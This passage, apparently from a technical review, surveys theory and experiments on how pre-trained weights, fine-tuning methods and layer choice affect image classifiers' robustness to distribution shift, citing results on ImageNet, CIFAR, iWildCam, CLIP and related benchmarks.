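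The theorem also assumes that the loss has a minimum. This fails when a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, because larger weights then always lower the loss. Large networks often fit their training sets perfectly, so this can happen in practice. The component outside the span still keeps its starting value, but it matters less as the other weights grow. Finally, the theorem describes training that runs to convergence. Fine-tuning is often short, and a model that stops early also keeps part of its starting value inside the span.

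### A new head on old features

In logistic regression there is only one layer of weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, added a second one. Their model is $f(x) = v^\top B x$, where the pre-trained matrix $B$ turns an image into $k$ features and the head $v$ combines them into a prediction. For squared error, the gradient of the first layer is

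$$\nabla_B \hat L = 2\sum_i r_i\, v\, x_i^\top, \qquad r_i = v^\top B x_i - y_i .$$

A step of size $\eta$ changes the features $Bx$ of an image $x$ by $-2\eta \sum_i r_i\,(x_i^\top x)\, v$, where the products $x_i^\top x$ measure how much the image overlaps with each training image. An image orthogonal to all the training images keeps its old features. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. The head also changes during fine-tuning, but it multiplies the features of every image. It ends up suited to the new features inside the span of the training images and is also applied to the old features outside it.

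A case with two inputs and one feature shows the size of the effect. Let the true label be $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$ and the pre-trained feature $x_1 + x_2$, so that $B = (1, 1)$ and the ideal head is $v = 2$. The fine-tuning data vary only $x_1$. Training can then change $v$ and the first weight $b_1$, but not the second weight, which stays at 1. It stops when $v\,b_1 = 2$. With very small steps, $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ change at the same rate, so $v^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value. These two equations determine the result:

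| Starting head | Final head $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Prediction for $x = (0, 1)$; true label 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.91 | 0.51 | 3.91 |

All four models fit the training data perfectly. Linear probing, which keeps $b_1$ at 1, would reach $v = 2$ from any starting value and predict correctly on every input.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version. Let $v_\star$ be the ideal head, $w_\star$ the ideal weights for the whole model and $v_0$ the starting head. They measure the starting head's error by $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$. At every moment of fine-tuning, the loss on shifted data satisfies

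$$\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{ood}}} \ge \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ bounds how far the pre-trained features are from the ideal ones, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. $\theta_{\max}$ is the angle between the directions the features respond to and the directions missing from the training data. Since the bound holds throughout training, stopping early doesn't avoid the problem.

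In the proof, the model can be right outside the span, where the features haven't changed, only if the head moves close to $v_\star$. But the head and the first layer change together, as $v$ and $b_1$ did in the example, so if the head moves far, the features inside the span also change a lot. The model then makes errors there instead.

The result assumes linear layers, squared error, very small steps and shifted data that vary in directions the training data lack. It also needs good features, because the bound subtracts $\epsilon$ and with poor features can fall below zero and rule nothing out. Kumar and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, full fine-tuning beats linear probing on unshifted data when the features are imperfect, because it can correct the features for that data.

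### Why a good starting head helps, and when it may not

The gradient of $B$ contains the errors $r_i$. A random head makes large errors at first, and fine-tuning spreads the correction over both layers. If linear probing has already fitted the head, the errors are small and the first layer changes little. This is the argument for training the head first and then fine-tuning all layers. Kumar and colleagues proved that this works when the pre-trained features are perfect. In that case the error after linear probing is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing, so the proof covers only a case where fine-tuning is unnecessary. They have no matching guarantee for imperfect features.

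One result suggests that the guarantee may fail when pre-training has missed a feature. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies labels that depend on $m+1$ features, of which pre-training has found $m$. The network uses the ReLU activation function, $\phi(z) = \max(z, 0)$. A spare hidden unit, which starts with tiny weights in a random direction, must learn the missing feature.

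Even with unlimited data, linear probing gives the old features the wrong output weights, because those weights compensate for the missing feature. Fine-tuning must later correct them, and it distorts the old features as it does so. In a simulation with 20 known features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples, head-first fine-tuning did well for the first few epochs, but by the end it had distorted the old features about as much as full fine-tuning.

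Their alternative is to train the head much faster than the first layer throughout. In the limiting case, the head is always the best one for the current features. A hidden unit can then turn at a speed inversely proportional to the square of its length. A spare unit with a hundredth of the others' length can turn 10,000 times faster, so it can find the new feature before the old ones have moved noticeably.

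Boursier and Flammarion proved that the number of examples this requires grows in proportion to the number of inputs $d$, however many features the network learned in pre-training. Learning all the features from scratch takes at least on the order of $md$ examples. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, features at right angles to one another, and $d$ at least on the order of $m^2$. In the simulation, penalizing changes to the hidden weights from their pre-trained values also worked well.

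The simulation has more examples than input dimensions, so the training data span every direction and none of the first-layer weights is guaranteed to keep its starting value. The old features survive because they change slowly. Boursier and Flammarion also test on the same kind of data they use for fine-tuning, so their result concerns learning from few examples rather than distribution shift.

### Changed inputs and changed labels

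In these models, the pre-trained features still suit the new data. But a new scanner or camera can change the input so much that the old first layer no longer extracts those features. Lee and colleagues analysed this case with a two-layer ReLU network, $f(x) = v^\top \phi(Bx)$, that fits the source data perfectly.

Suppose that the shift multiplies every input by an invertible matrix $A$ and leaves the labels alone. Lee and colleagues' first proposition is that some new first layer always gives zero loss with the old head. The layer is $B A^{-1}$, since

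$$v^\top\phi(BA^{-1}\,Ax) = v^\top\phi(Bx).$$

They also show that a new head may not be enough. For example, the inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ might be positive, with label $x_1 + x_2$. The source network passes each input through its own hidden unit and adds the results, so $B$ is the identity matrix and $v = (1, 1)$. The shift flips the sign of $x_2$.

The source inputs $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 5)$, with labels 3 and 6, become $(1, -2)$ and $(1, -5)$. With a frozen first layer, ReLU turns both into the features $(1, 0)$. Every head must give them the same prediction, and the best compromise, 4.5, is wrong by 1.5 on each. Changing the first layer to

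$$B' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

restores the features $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 5)$, and the old head gives the right labels again.

The proposition guarantees that a suitable first layer exists, but not that gradient descent will find it. After the flip, the second hidden unit receives only negative values, where ReLU is flat, so its weights get no gradient and training cannot reach $B'$. In this example the first unit can compensate, because it outputs $x_1 + x_2$ by itself if its weights move from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -1)$. Lee and colleagues' own example flips the sign of every input. All hidden units then output zero with zero gradient, so gradient descent cannot adapt either layer, although the right first layer exists.

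The assumption of an invertible linear change also covers only some image corruptions. Lee and colleagues say that brightness shifts and Gaussian blur fit it, but pixelation doesn't because it destroys information. Random noise differs from image to image, so no fixed matrix can remove it. Blur is invertible in theory, but if it reduces a fine pattern to 1% of its strength, undoing the blur means amplifying that pattern a hundredfold, along with any noise in it.

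Lee and colleagues' second proposition covers the reverse case, in which the inputs stay the same and every label is multiplied by a number $t$. Replacing the head $v$ with $tv$ gives zero loss, so changing the head is always enough, but changing only the first layer may not be. If the labels in the example become $-(x_1 + x_2)$, the head $(-1, -1)$ fits them. With the old head $(1, 1)$, the network sums ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so no first layer can produce a negative prediction.

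This failure depends on the sign of $t$. If $t$ is positive, multiplying the first layer by $t$ works just as well as changing the head, since $\phi(tz) = t\,\phi(z)$. Real networks also have heads with both positive and negative weights, which gives the layers below more room to adjust. The two propositions therefore show only that either layer can be the wrong one to train. The evidence for what usually happens comes from Lee and colleagues' image experiments.

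### Few examples and a head that already works

When the target dataset is small, training only the first layer can beat training both layers. Lee and colleagues proved this for a linear network with a single feature, $f(x) = v\,b^\top x$, pre-trained from random weights to zero loss on the source data. Half of the target inputs come from the source distribution, and half vary in $d_{\mathrm{orth}}$ new directions orthogonal to the source inputs. Source and target labels come from the same linear function.

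The theorem applies when the number of target examples is greater than $10\,d_{\mathrm{orth}}\ln(2/\delta)$ but less than the number of directions in which the source data vary. With five new directions ($d_{\mathrm{orth}} = 5$) and $\delta = 0.05$, 200 examples are enough if the source data vary in more than 200 directions. First-layer tuning then reaches zero loss on the target distribution with a probability of at least 95%, while full fine-tuning has a positive loss throughout training.

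To see why, suppose that the label is $x_1 + x_2$ and that only $x_1$ varies in the source data. Pre-training sets $v = 1$ and $b_1 = 1$ but leaves $b_2$ at its random starting value, say 0.1. In the few target examples, only $x_2$ happens to vary. First-layer tuning raises $b_2$ to 1 and changes nothing else, so the model gives both inputs the correct weight.

Full fine-tuning raises $b_2$ and $v$ together until $v\,b_2 = 1$. The difference $v^2 - b_2^2$ stays at 0.99, which gives $b_2 = 0.79$ and $v = 1.27$. For the source input $(1, 0)$, the model now predicts 1.27 instead of the correct value, 1, which it predicted before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has therefore caused some forgetting of the source task, even though none of the fine-tuning examples conflicted with it.

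The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss. If the true weight of $x_2$ were 0.2 instead of 1, the head would rise only to 1.014, an error of 1.4%. Whether the damage matters depends on how far the new directions require the weights to move.

Kumar and colleagues' theorem favours freezing the first layer, while Lee and colleagues' favours freezing the head. In both, fine-tuning does damage because the shared head changes for all inputs while the first layer changes only for some. The theorems favour different parts because the best choice is to freeze whichever part is already right. Kumar and colleagues start from good features and an untrained head, as when an ImageNet network gets a new head for a new task. Lee and colleagues start from a network that already performs the task, with a head that suits the source features.

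### How starting weights affect the speed of learning

Pre-trained weights can also influence what a model learns inside the span of the data, as diagonal linear networks show. These networks give each input coordinate its own pair of weights and multiply the two to get the coordinate's coefficient, $\beta_j = v_j w_j$. To first order, a gradient step changes $\beta_j$ in proportion to $v_j^2 + w_j^2$, so coordinates with large pre-trained weights adapt faster than those that pre-training left near zero. When many solutions fit a small dataset, gradient descent favours those that rely on the pre-trained features.

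*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives exactly which solution fine-tuning reaches in a version with separate pairs of weights for positive and negative coefficients. Among all solutions that fit the fine-tuning data, it is the one with the smallest total penalty, and the penalty on a coordinate falls as its pre-trained coefficient grows. Suppose both layers start pre-training at the same small scale, 0.001 in the paper's units, and fine-tuning starts with a head of zeros. Under the paper's formula, the penalty for a new coefficient of 1 is then about 13 times as large on a coordinate that pre-training did not use as on one with a pre-trained coefficient of 1.

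The preference also depends on the relative size of the layers' weights before pre-training. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layer let the network reuse old features and refine them, which helps when the new task needs only some of those features. Anguita and colleagues found that the same settings affect generalisation in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 and street numbers. Their formulas for the error rely on the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous.

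*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) shows how much this preference can reduce the data needed. Suppose pre-training has found all but $m$ of the $s$ relevant coordinates, with the right signs, and no irrelevant ones. Fine-tuning on noiseless data then needs on the order of $s + m\log d$ examples, because only the missing coordinates must be found among all $d$ inputs. If pre-training also picked up irrelevant coordinates, fine-tuning can keep them.

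### Deep networks

The gradient rule is exact for a fully connected first layer, however many non-linear layers follow it. But the first layer of an image network is usually convolutional, and its filters receive small patches rather than whole images. A first-layer filter in ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights and receives thousands of patches from every image. The patches from a single photograph can therefore vary in all 147 directions, even if only slightly in some. When they do, no part of the filter keeps its starting value exactly.

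In a linear model trained with squared error, the weights change slowly along directions in which the training inputs are small. Let $u$ be one of the data's principal directions, and let $\lambda$ be the average of $(u^\top x)^2$ over the training inputs. After training time $t$, measured in suitable units, the weights' distance from their best value along $u$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$ times its starting value. If $\lambda$ is a hundred times smaller, learning that direction takes a hundred times as long. Blurred photographs contain little fine detail, so fine-tuning on them would probably change a filter's response to fine detail only slowly.

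The optimiser matters too. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, rescales the step for each weight separately. If all training inputs are multiples of $(1, 0.1)$, ordinary gradient descent moves the weights only along that line. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, which takes them outside the span of the training inputs. Lee and colleagues used Adam in their image experiments, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the related AdamW, so neither group's experiments meet the conditions of its own theory. AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, including in directions outside the span. The effect is small in a short run. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, 20,000 steps shrink a weight by about 2%.

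Above the first layer, the inputs are features that change during training, so a direction missing at the start can appear later. In *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-layer non-linear network after one gradient step from random weights. The first layer changes almost entirely along the differences between the averages of the training classes. With ten classes, these differences span at most nine directions, far fewer than the images do. If two new inputs differ only at right angles to those directions, only the network's random initial features can distinguish them. Training can therefore leave directions unused even in a network with a non-linear activation, but one step from random weights is very different from fine-tuning a pre-trained network.

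Kumar and colleagues measured the effect in a real network, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet without labels. They fine-tuned it on 17 kinds of animal and tested it on other subtypes of the same animals, such as brown bears after training on black bears. The features moved by an average of 0.0188 on images like those in training and 0.0167 on the new subtypes. They moved less on the new subtypes, as predicted, but still almost 90% as far, whereas in the linear model the features of an input outside the span don't move at all. This is a mild test because the two groups of photographs have much in common, but it shows that fine-tuning a deep network changes its features well beyond the images it trains on.

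## Pre-trained and randomly initialised models compared under shift

In linear models, starting weights matter only for inputs that the fine-tuning data don't cover. If deep networks behave similarly, pre-training should help little when target images are plentiful and the test images resemble them, and more when the test images are of a new kind. Researchers have tested this by holding the task fixed and changing only the starting weights.

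### Longer training from random weights

In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects, on COCO, a set of about 118,000 photographs of everyday scenes. They made two changes so that training from scratch would work. The first was to use forms of normalisation that work with few images per processor. Batch normalisation rescales features using averages over the images in the current training step, and these averages are unreliable in object detection because the images are large and only a few fit in memory at once. A pre-trained network can keep its averages from ImageNet, but a network with random weights has none.

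The second change was longer training. The table gives average precision, a detection score out of 100, for a ResNet-50 version.

| Training steps on COCO | From scratch | From ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

Pre-training seems to give a 3.5-point advantage after 180,000 steps, a typical length for fine-tuning, but none after 540,000. Giving the randomly initialised network the longer run is fair because the pre-trained network has already made a hundred passes over ImageNet. ImageNet training plus the short run processes about 9.5 trillion pixels, and the long run from scratch about 9.1 trillion, based on the paper's figures for image size and number of passes.

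The networks trained from scratch also scored about a point higher when a predicted box had to overlap the true one closely. ImageNet labels don't give an object's position, which may be why the pre-trained weights didn't help with this.

With less data, training from scratch kept up for longer than most people would have expected and then failed abruptly:

| COCO training images | From scratch | From ImageNet weights |
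|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

With 1,000 images, the network trained from scratch fitted its training set as well as the pre-trained one did, so its lower score was due to overfitting. Tuning its training settings separately raised the score only to 5.4.

On PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset, training from scratch never caught up with pre-training (77.6 against 82.7), even with 15,000 training images. He et al. suspect that VOC has too few labelled objects, at 2.3 per image compared with about 7 in COCO. The total object counts support this explanation, since training from scratch kept up with roughly 70,000 objects (10,000 COCO images) but fell behind with about 35,000 (VOC) and 25,000 (3,500 COCO images).

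All these tests used photographs of the same kind as the training set, so they don't measure accuracy under distribution shift. They do show that ImageNet weights are unnecessary for accuracy when the target data are plentiful.

### Wrong labels, rare classes and confidence

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, accepted that training from scratch can match pre-training on accuracy and looked for other benefits of pre-training. They pre-trained networks on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then fine-tuned all layers on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

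Hendrycks and colleagues replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones. Averaged over all noise levels, pre-training cut the error from 28.7% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 39.1% on CIFAR-100. Longer training can't close this gap, because the network eventually memorises the wrong labels. The pre-trained networks needed only 10 passes through the data, compared with 100 for networks trained from scratch, so some of their advantage may come from stopping before they memorised much. The gain didn't depend on ImageNet containing classes related to those in CIFAR-10. After the researchers removed 153 such classes, the error was 14.5%.

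Pre-training also improved the networks' calibration, which is how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 6.4 to 2.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 13.3 to 3.6 on CIFAR-100. Low confidence also became a better sign that an image belonged to none of the classes the network was trained on, although the improvement was small on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 ImageNet classes at low resolution.

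When some classes had far fewer images than others, pre-training cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 23.7% to 8.0%. But removing images to create the imbalance also shrank the training set, so part of this gain may be the usual advantage of pre-training when training data is limited.

The paper's best-known result is a rise in accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10, which required adversarial training on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Pre-training without attacks gave no substantial protection. This fits the later finding that CIFAR-10 networks initialised with ordinary ImageNet weights can be more fragile than randomly initialised ones.

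Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, also studied training with wrong labels. They added a third starting point, a network pre-trained on the target images without labels, and trained every network for 10 passes over CIFAR-10 with its noisy labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Share of wrong labels | From scratch | ImageNet weights | Label-free training on CIFAR-10 |
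|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| 40% | 73.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| 60% | 59.5 | 74.0 | 77.5 |
| 80% | 27.3 | 33.7 | 57.2 |

The paper says that ImageNet weights offer little or no advantage over training from scratch as label noise increases. Its results support this only at 80% noise, where the gain of 6.4 points is smaller than the spread between runs. At 60% noise, the gain is 14.5 points, the largest in the table. There is firmer evidence that label-free training on the target images works much better than ImageNet weights when most labels are wrong.

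Two details of the design limit the comparison. Ten passes are too few for a network with random weights, which reached only 83.3% even with correct labels, so any pre-training looks good by comparison. The networks also had 3 by 3 filters in the first layer, whereas the standard ImageNet ResNet-18 has 7 by 7. Unless the team pre-trained a special version, the first layer of the "ImageNet" network started from random weights.

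On a million clothing pictures, about 40% of them wrongly labelled, label-free training on the target images again beat ImageNet weights. On a segmentation task with only about 1,500 training images, ImageNet weights were far better, and starting from them before the label-free training worked best.

### Separate trends for camera-trap photographs

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on several tasks to find out whether pre-training helps when the test images change. They plotted each model's accuracy under shift against its ordinary accuracy. Changing the architecture, training time or amount of training data usually moved a model along a line but not off it. On CIFAR-10 and on satellite images from later years, models pre-trained on ImageNet fell on the same line as models trained from scratch. Their effective robustness, which is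 accuracy under shift beyond what the line predicts, was therefore about zero.

The exception was iWildCam, where the pre-trained models followed a separate line above that of the randomly initialised models. iWildCam is a set of camera-trap photographs in which the shifted test images come from cameras absent from the training set, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds.

A straight line doesn't always describe the relationship between accuracy on familiar and shifted data well. It explained 88% of the variance among the pre-trained iWildCam models but only 54% among those trained from scratch, so the baseline for effective robustness is imprecise. On tissue slides from a new hospital, there was hardly any trend. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on the new one, and ImageNet weights didn't make the results more regular. *Accuracy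 on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the relationship can become nearly inverse when models memorise noisy data.

### What the pre-training images need to contain

In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used iWildCam to find out which properties of ImageNet produce the higher line. They pre-trained several convolutional architectures on altered versions of ImageNet and other datasets, then fine-tuned them on 129,809 camera-trap images. They scored the models by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and then averages across species, so rare animals count as much as common ones.

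The amount of pre-training data had the largest effect. With 5,000 ImageNet images, or five per class, models were about as robust as those trained from scratch. With 25,000, they were clearly more robust, although this is only about a fifth as many images as the fine-tuning set. More images raised the line further. This effect seems to have a limit, because CLIP models pre-trained on up to 400 million captioned images fell on the same line as models pre-trained on ImageNet.

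The subjects of the pre-training images made little difference. Ramanujan and colleagues pre-trained some models on ImageNet's animal classes and others on its object classes, with about 600,000 images each. Although every target class is an animal, both groups had about the same effective robustness, and the models pre-trained on animals scored only slightly higher overall. Animals in the object photographs are unlikely to explain this similarity, since experts had found both kinds of label in only 1.1% of a sample of ImageNet images. Pre-training on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, was no better than pre-training on ImageNet.

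Robustness fell gradually as labels became coarser. Merging the 1,000 classes into 232 reduced it slightly, and pre-training with only five very broad classes still gave better results than training from scratch. With the total number of images fixed, robustness did not depend on how many classes they came from, or on whether each broad class contained four kinds of thing or twelve.

The appearance of the pre-training images mattered. Fractal patterns helped more than no pre-training, but less than the same number of photographs. Realistic images generated from text by Stable Diffusion helped as much as photographs when there were 150,000 of each, and slightly less at about 1.2 million.

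These results fit the idea that pre-training provides general visual features rather than knowledge of particular classes. The experiments don't show which layers hold the features, because all layers changed during fine-tuning.

These results may also be specific to iWildCam. The researchers repeated the comparison on DomainNet, which has the same classes in several styles, by fine-tuning on one style and testing on another. For most pairs of styles, pre-trained models and models trained from scratch followed the same line. A clear gap appeared when they fine-tuned on infographics and tested on sketches. For that pair, merging ImageNet's classes into 232 removed the whole benefit of pre-training, while on iWildCam it had removed very little.

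### In-support and out-of-support shifts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether pre-training can help with out-of-support shifts, where a model has to extrapolate to new kinds of input, but not with in-support shifts. They had drawn this rule from logistic regression.

Models often fail under in-support shifts because their fine-tuning data are biased. Suppose 90% of the cats in the fine-tuning photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, while most cats in the test photographs are outdoors. The fine-tuning data include outdoor cats, but too few to stop the model from relying on the background. By the rule, pre-training won't correct this reliance.

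Most of these experiments use ImageNet for fine-tuning, after pre-training that is usually on larger collections, including Instagram photographs and up to two billion captioned web images. They therefore test the effect of pre-training in general, not the effect of ImageNet weights.

The researchers first compared 78 published models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 that were pre-trained before ImageNet training. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by nearly the same procedure as the original, no pre-trained model had effective robustness above 1.80%. Some of the pre-trained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, which has drawings of the same classes. A larger model or more pre-training data therefore doesn't guarantee improvement on every shift.

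#### Four artificial shifts

The published models differ in many ways, so the researchers also built shifts whose type they could control. All four start from ImageNet:

| Shift | Fine-tuning images | Test images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | random tints | in-support |
| Label frequency | 500 of the classes are rare | the other 500 classes are rare | in-support |
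| Unseen tint | no added tint | random tints | out-of-support |
| Flip | upright | upside down | out-of-support |

A tint mixes 75% of each pixel's original value with 25% of a single colour. The two tint shifts make a particularly good comparison because their test images have the same kind of tint and only their fine-tuning images differ.

For the baseline, the researchers trained a ViT from scratch and tested it at many points during training. They then fine-tuned two pre-trained ViTs, one of them CLIP. The fine-tuned models' effective robustness was close to zero on both in-support shifts and substantial on both out-of-support shifts. Training the head first didn't help on the in-support shifts.

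There were two exceptions. Pre-training gave some effective robustness when 90% of the fine-tuning images had their class's tint. So few images had random tints that the shift was nearly out-of-support, which suggests that in-support and out-of-support shifts differ by degree. CLIP also stayed robust to the spurious tint when fine-tuning was very short or used very small steps, but only because it had learned little from the biased data, and it was less accurate on both kinds of image.

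#### Dividing natural shifts

Natural test sets usually contain both kinds of image. For example, some sketches could pass for photographs. To separate them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from those in the shifted dataset. Its output gives an estimate of how much more likely an image $x$ is under one distribution than under the other:

$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{shift}}(x)} = \frac{p(\mathrm{ref}\mid x)}{p(\mathrm{shift}\mid x)} \cdot \frac{p(\mathrm{shift})}{p(\mathrm{ref})}.$$

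The last factor corrects for the different numbers of images from the two sources. An image counts as out-of-support if the ratio is below 0.2, meaning it is more than five times as likely under the shifted distribution.

| Dataset | In-support images | Out-of-support images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 |

On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, pre-trained models had much higher effective robustness on out-of-support images than on in-support ones. The out-of-support images are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement, but the difference remained large after reweighting them to match the difficulty of the in-support images. The estimate for in-support sketches is rough because there were only 162 of them.

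ImageNet-V2 fits the rule less well. The method put four-fifths of its images in the out-of-support group, yet pre-training barely helped on them. The researchers suggest that V2 looks much like ImageNet and that models do worse on it because its images are harder. If so, the classifier was probably detecting differences that don't matter for recognising objects. An image can therefore be measurably new without requiring the kind of extrapolation that pre-training improves.

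#### Correcting the bias separately

If pre-training doesn't correct dataset bias, combining it with a method that does should work better than either alone. The researchers tested this on satellite images from later years, scoring each model by its accuracy on the worst region. They pre-trained with CLIP and corrected the bias by retraining the last layer with equal weight on every region. Each step improved this accuracy, the combination improved it most, and the two steps mostly corrected errors on different images. However, the retraining images came from a shifted validation set, so some of that step's gain may come from exposure to the shift rather than from weighting the regions equally.

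In CelebA, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, and models trained on it to recognise blond hair do badly on blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave little effective robustness over training from scratch.

The researchers then made a set of just 64 images from 32 photographs of women, pairing each photograph with a copy in which an image-editing model had changed the hair from blond to brown or black, or the reverse. Only the hair changed, so no other feature could predict the label. Fine-tuning CLIP on these images gave high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though the set included no men. Models trained from scratch on such images were also robust but much less accurate, even with many more examples. A set of 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also worked well with CLIP, though not quite as well as the edited set.

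Unlike an ImageNet network, CLIP could attempt the task before training on any of the 64 images, because its classification head was built from the words "blond" and "non-blond". The experiment shows that a small, unbiased dataset can be better than a large, biased one when pre-training has already supplied most of what the task requires. With ImageNet weights, 64 images might not be enough.

### Biases that come from pre-training

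Pre-training can also introduce biases that the fine-tuning data don't have. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) tested this with backdoor attacks, in which someone adds images to the pre-training data so that the network associates a chosen pattern with a particular answer. A few planted images were enough for the bias to carry over to the new task. In some settings it persisted even when the researchers removed the bias from the target dataset. The theorem for logistic regression wouldn't predict this if the target images contained the pattern, because the fine-tuning data would then determine the pattern's weight.

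The same happens with features that nobody planted. In an example from the paper described by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 is highly sensitive to tennis balls, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10, while a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch is not. If tennis balls began to appear in the test images, the pre-trained network would be less robust. This shift would be out-of-support, so pre-training can help with such shifts but does not always do so.

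### Robustness lost during fine-tuning

Even when pre-training has made a model robust, fine-tuning can undo the benefit. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, measured the loss with a benchmark called ImageNet-RIB. It consists of eight variants of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons, corrupted images and photographs from unusual angles. The researchers fine-tuned a model on one variant, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for each variant. If $A_{\mathrm{pre}}^{(j)}$ is the model's accuracy on dataset $j$ beforehand and $A_i^{(j)}$ its accuracy after fine-tuning on dataset $i$, the score is the average change:

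$$\mathrm{RI}_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\mathrm{pre}}^{(j)}\right), \qquad n = 8.$$

In the main comparison, all models had trained on ImageNet-1k before the test. A ViT with no other pre-training started with an average accuracy of 42.7% on the eight variants. One first pre-trained on ImageNet-21k started at 57.8%, and one first pre-trained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion captioned web images, started at 61.5%.

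Full fine-tuning on small datasets could reverse the order. The LAION-2B model lost so much accuracy on the other variants that it ended up below models with far less pre-training. The same happened to a model pre-trained on 400 million LAION images, but not to one pre-trained on 100 million. The ViT pre-trained only on ImageNet-1k gained 1.3 points on average. It lost 4.0 points after fine-tuning on a set of difficult photographs and gained 5.9 after fine-tuning on corrupted images. The 5.9-point gain may be too high, because the corrupted images, cartoons and drawings are all altered versions of ImageNet validation photographs, so the same scenes could have appeared in both training and testing.

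The collapse occurred only in models trained on captions, as CLIP is, including versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. Models pre-trained with class labels, including those from ImageNet-21k, didn't show it, so more diverse pre-training doesn't necessarily make robustness more fragile. Within the CLIP family, the collapse grew with the amount of pre-training data, so both the training method and the scale may contribute. It also doesn't affect every task. The CLIP models that Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned on about 130,000 camera-trap images were as robust as expected from the trend for ImageNet weights.

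How much robustness survives also depends on the fine-tuning method. For the ImageNet-1k model, averaging the original weights with those of three fine-tuned versions, two of them trained with penalties for departing from the original model, raised the mean gain from 1.3 to 3.9 points. For the LAION-2B models, linear probing, which trains only the head, worked best. This suggests that the damage Hwang and colleagues saw was in the layers below the head. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a robot-control model. As it learned new tasks, the model kept its skill on earlier ones under familiar conditions but mostly failed at them when the lighting, camera angle or layout changed.

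## Choosing layers and training order with labelled data from the new domain

Full fine-tuning can damage layers that already suit the new data. With some labelled images from the target domain, an engineer could train only the layers that need to change, but first has to identify them. Engineers usually retrain the top of the network. Lee and colleagues tested the alternatives by training one block at a time.

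### Training a single block

In each experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a network on the source domain and then fine-tuned it on a small labelled target set, once with all layers trainable and once for each block with the other blocks frozen. The target sets contained 1,000 corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 5,000 corrupted ImageNet images (five per class), 50 images per class for the datasets with new subtypes, and 400 images each for the bird and face datasets. The table gives percentage accuracy on target images not used for fine-tuning.

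| Shift | Weights before source training | All layers | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | random | 79.9 | 82.8 (first block) |
| ImageNet, corrupted | ImageNet | 50.7 | 51.6 (first block) |
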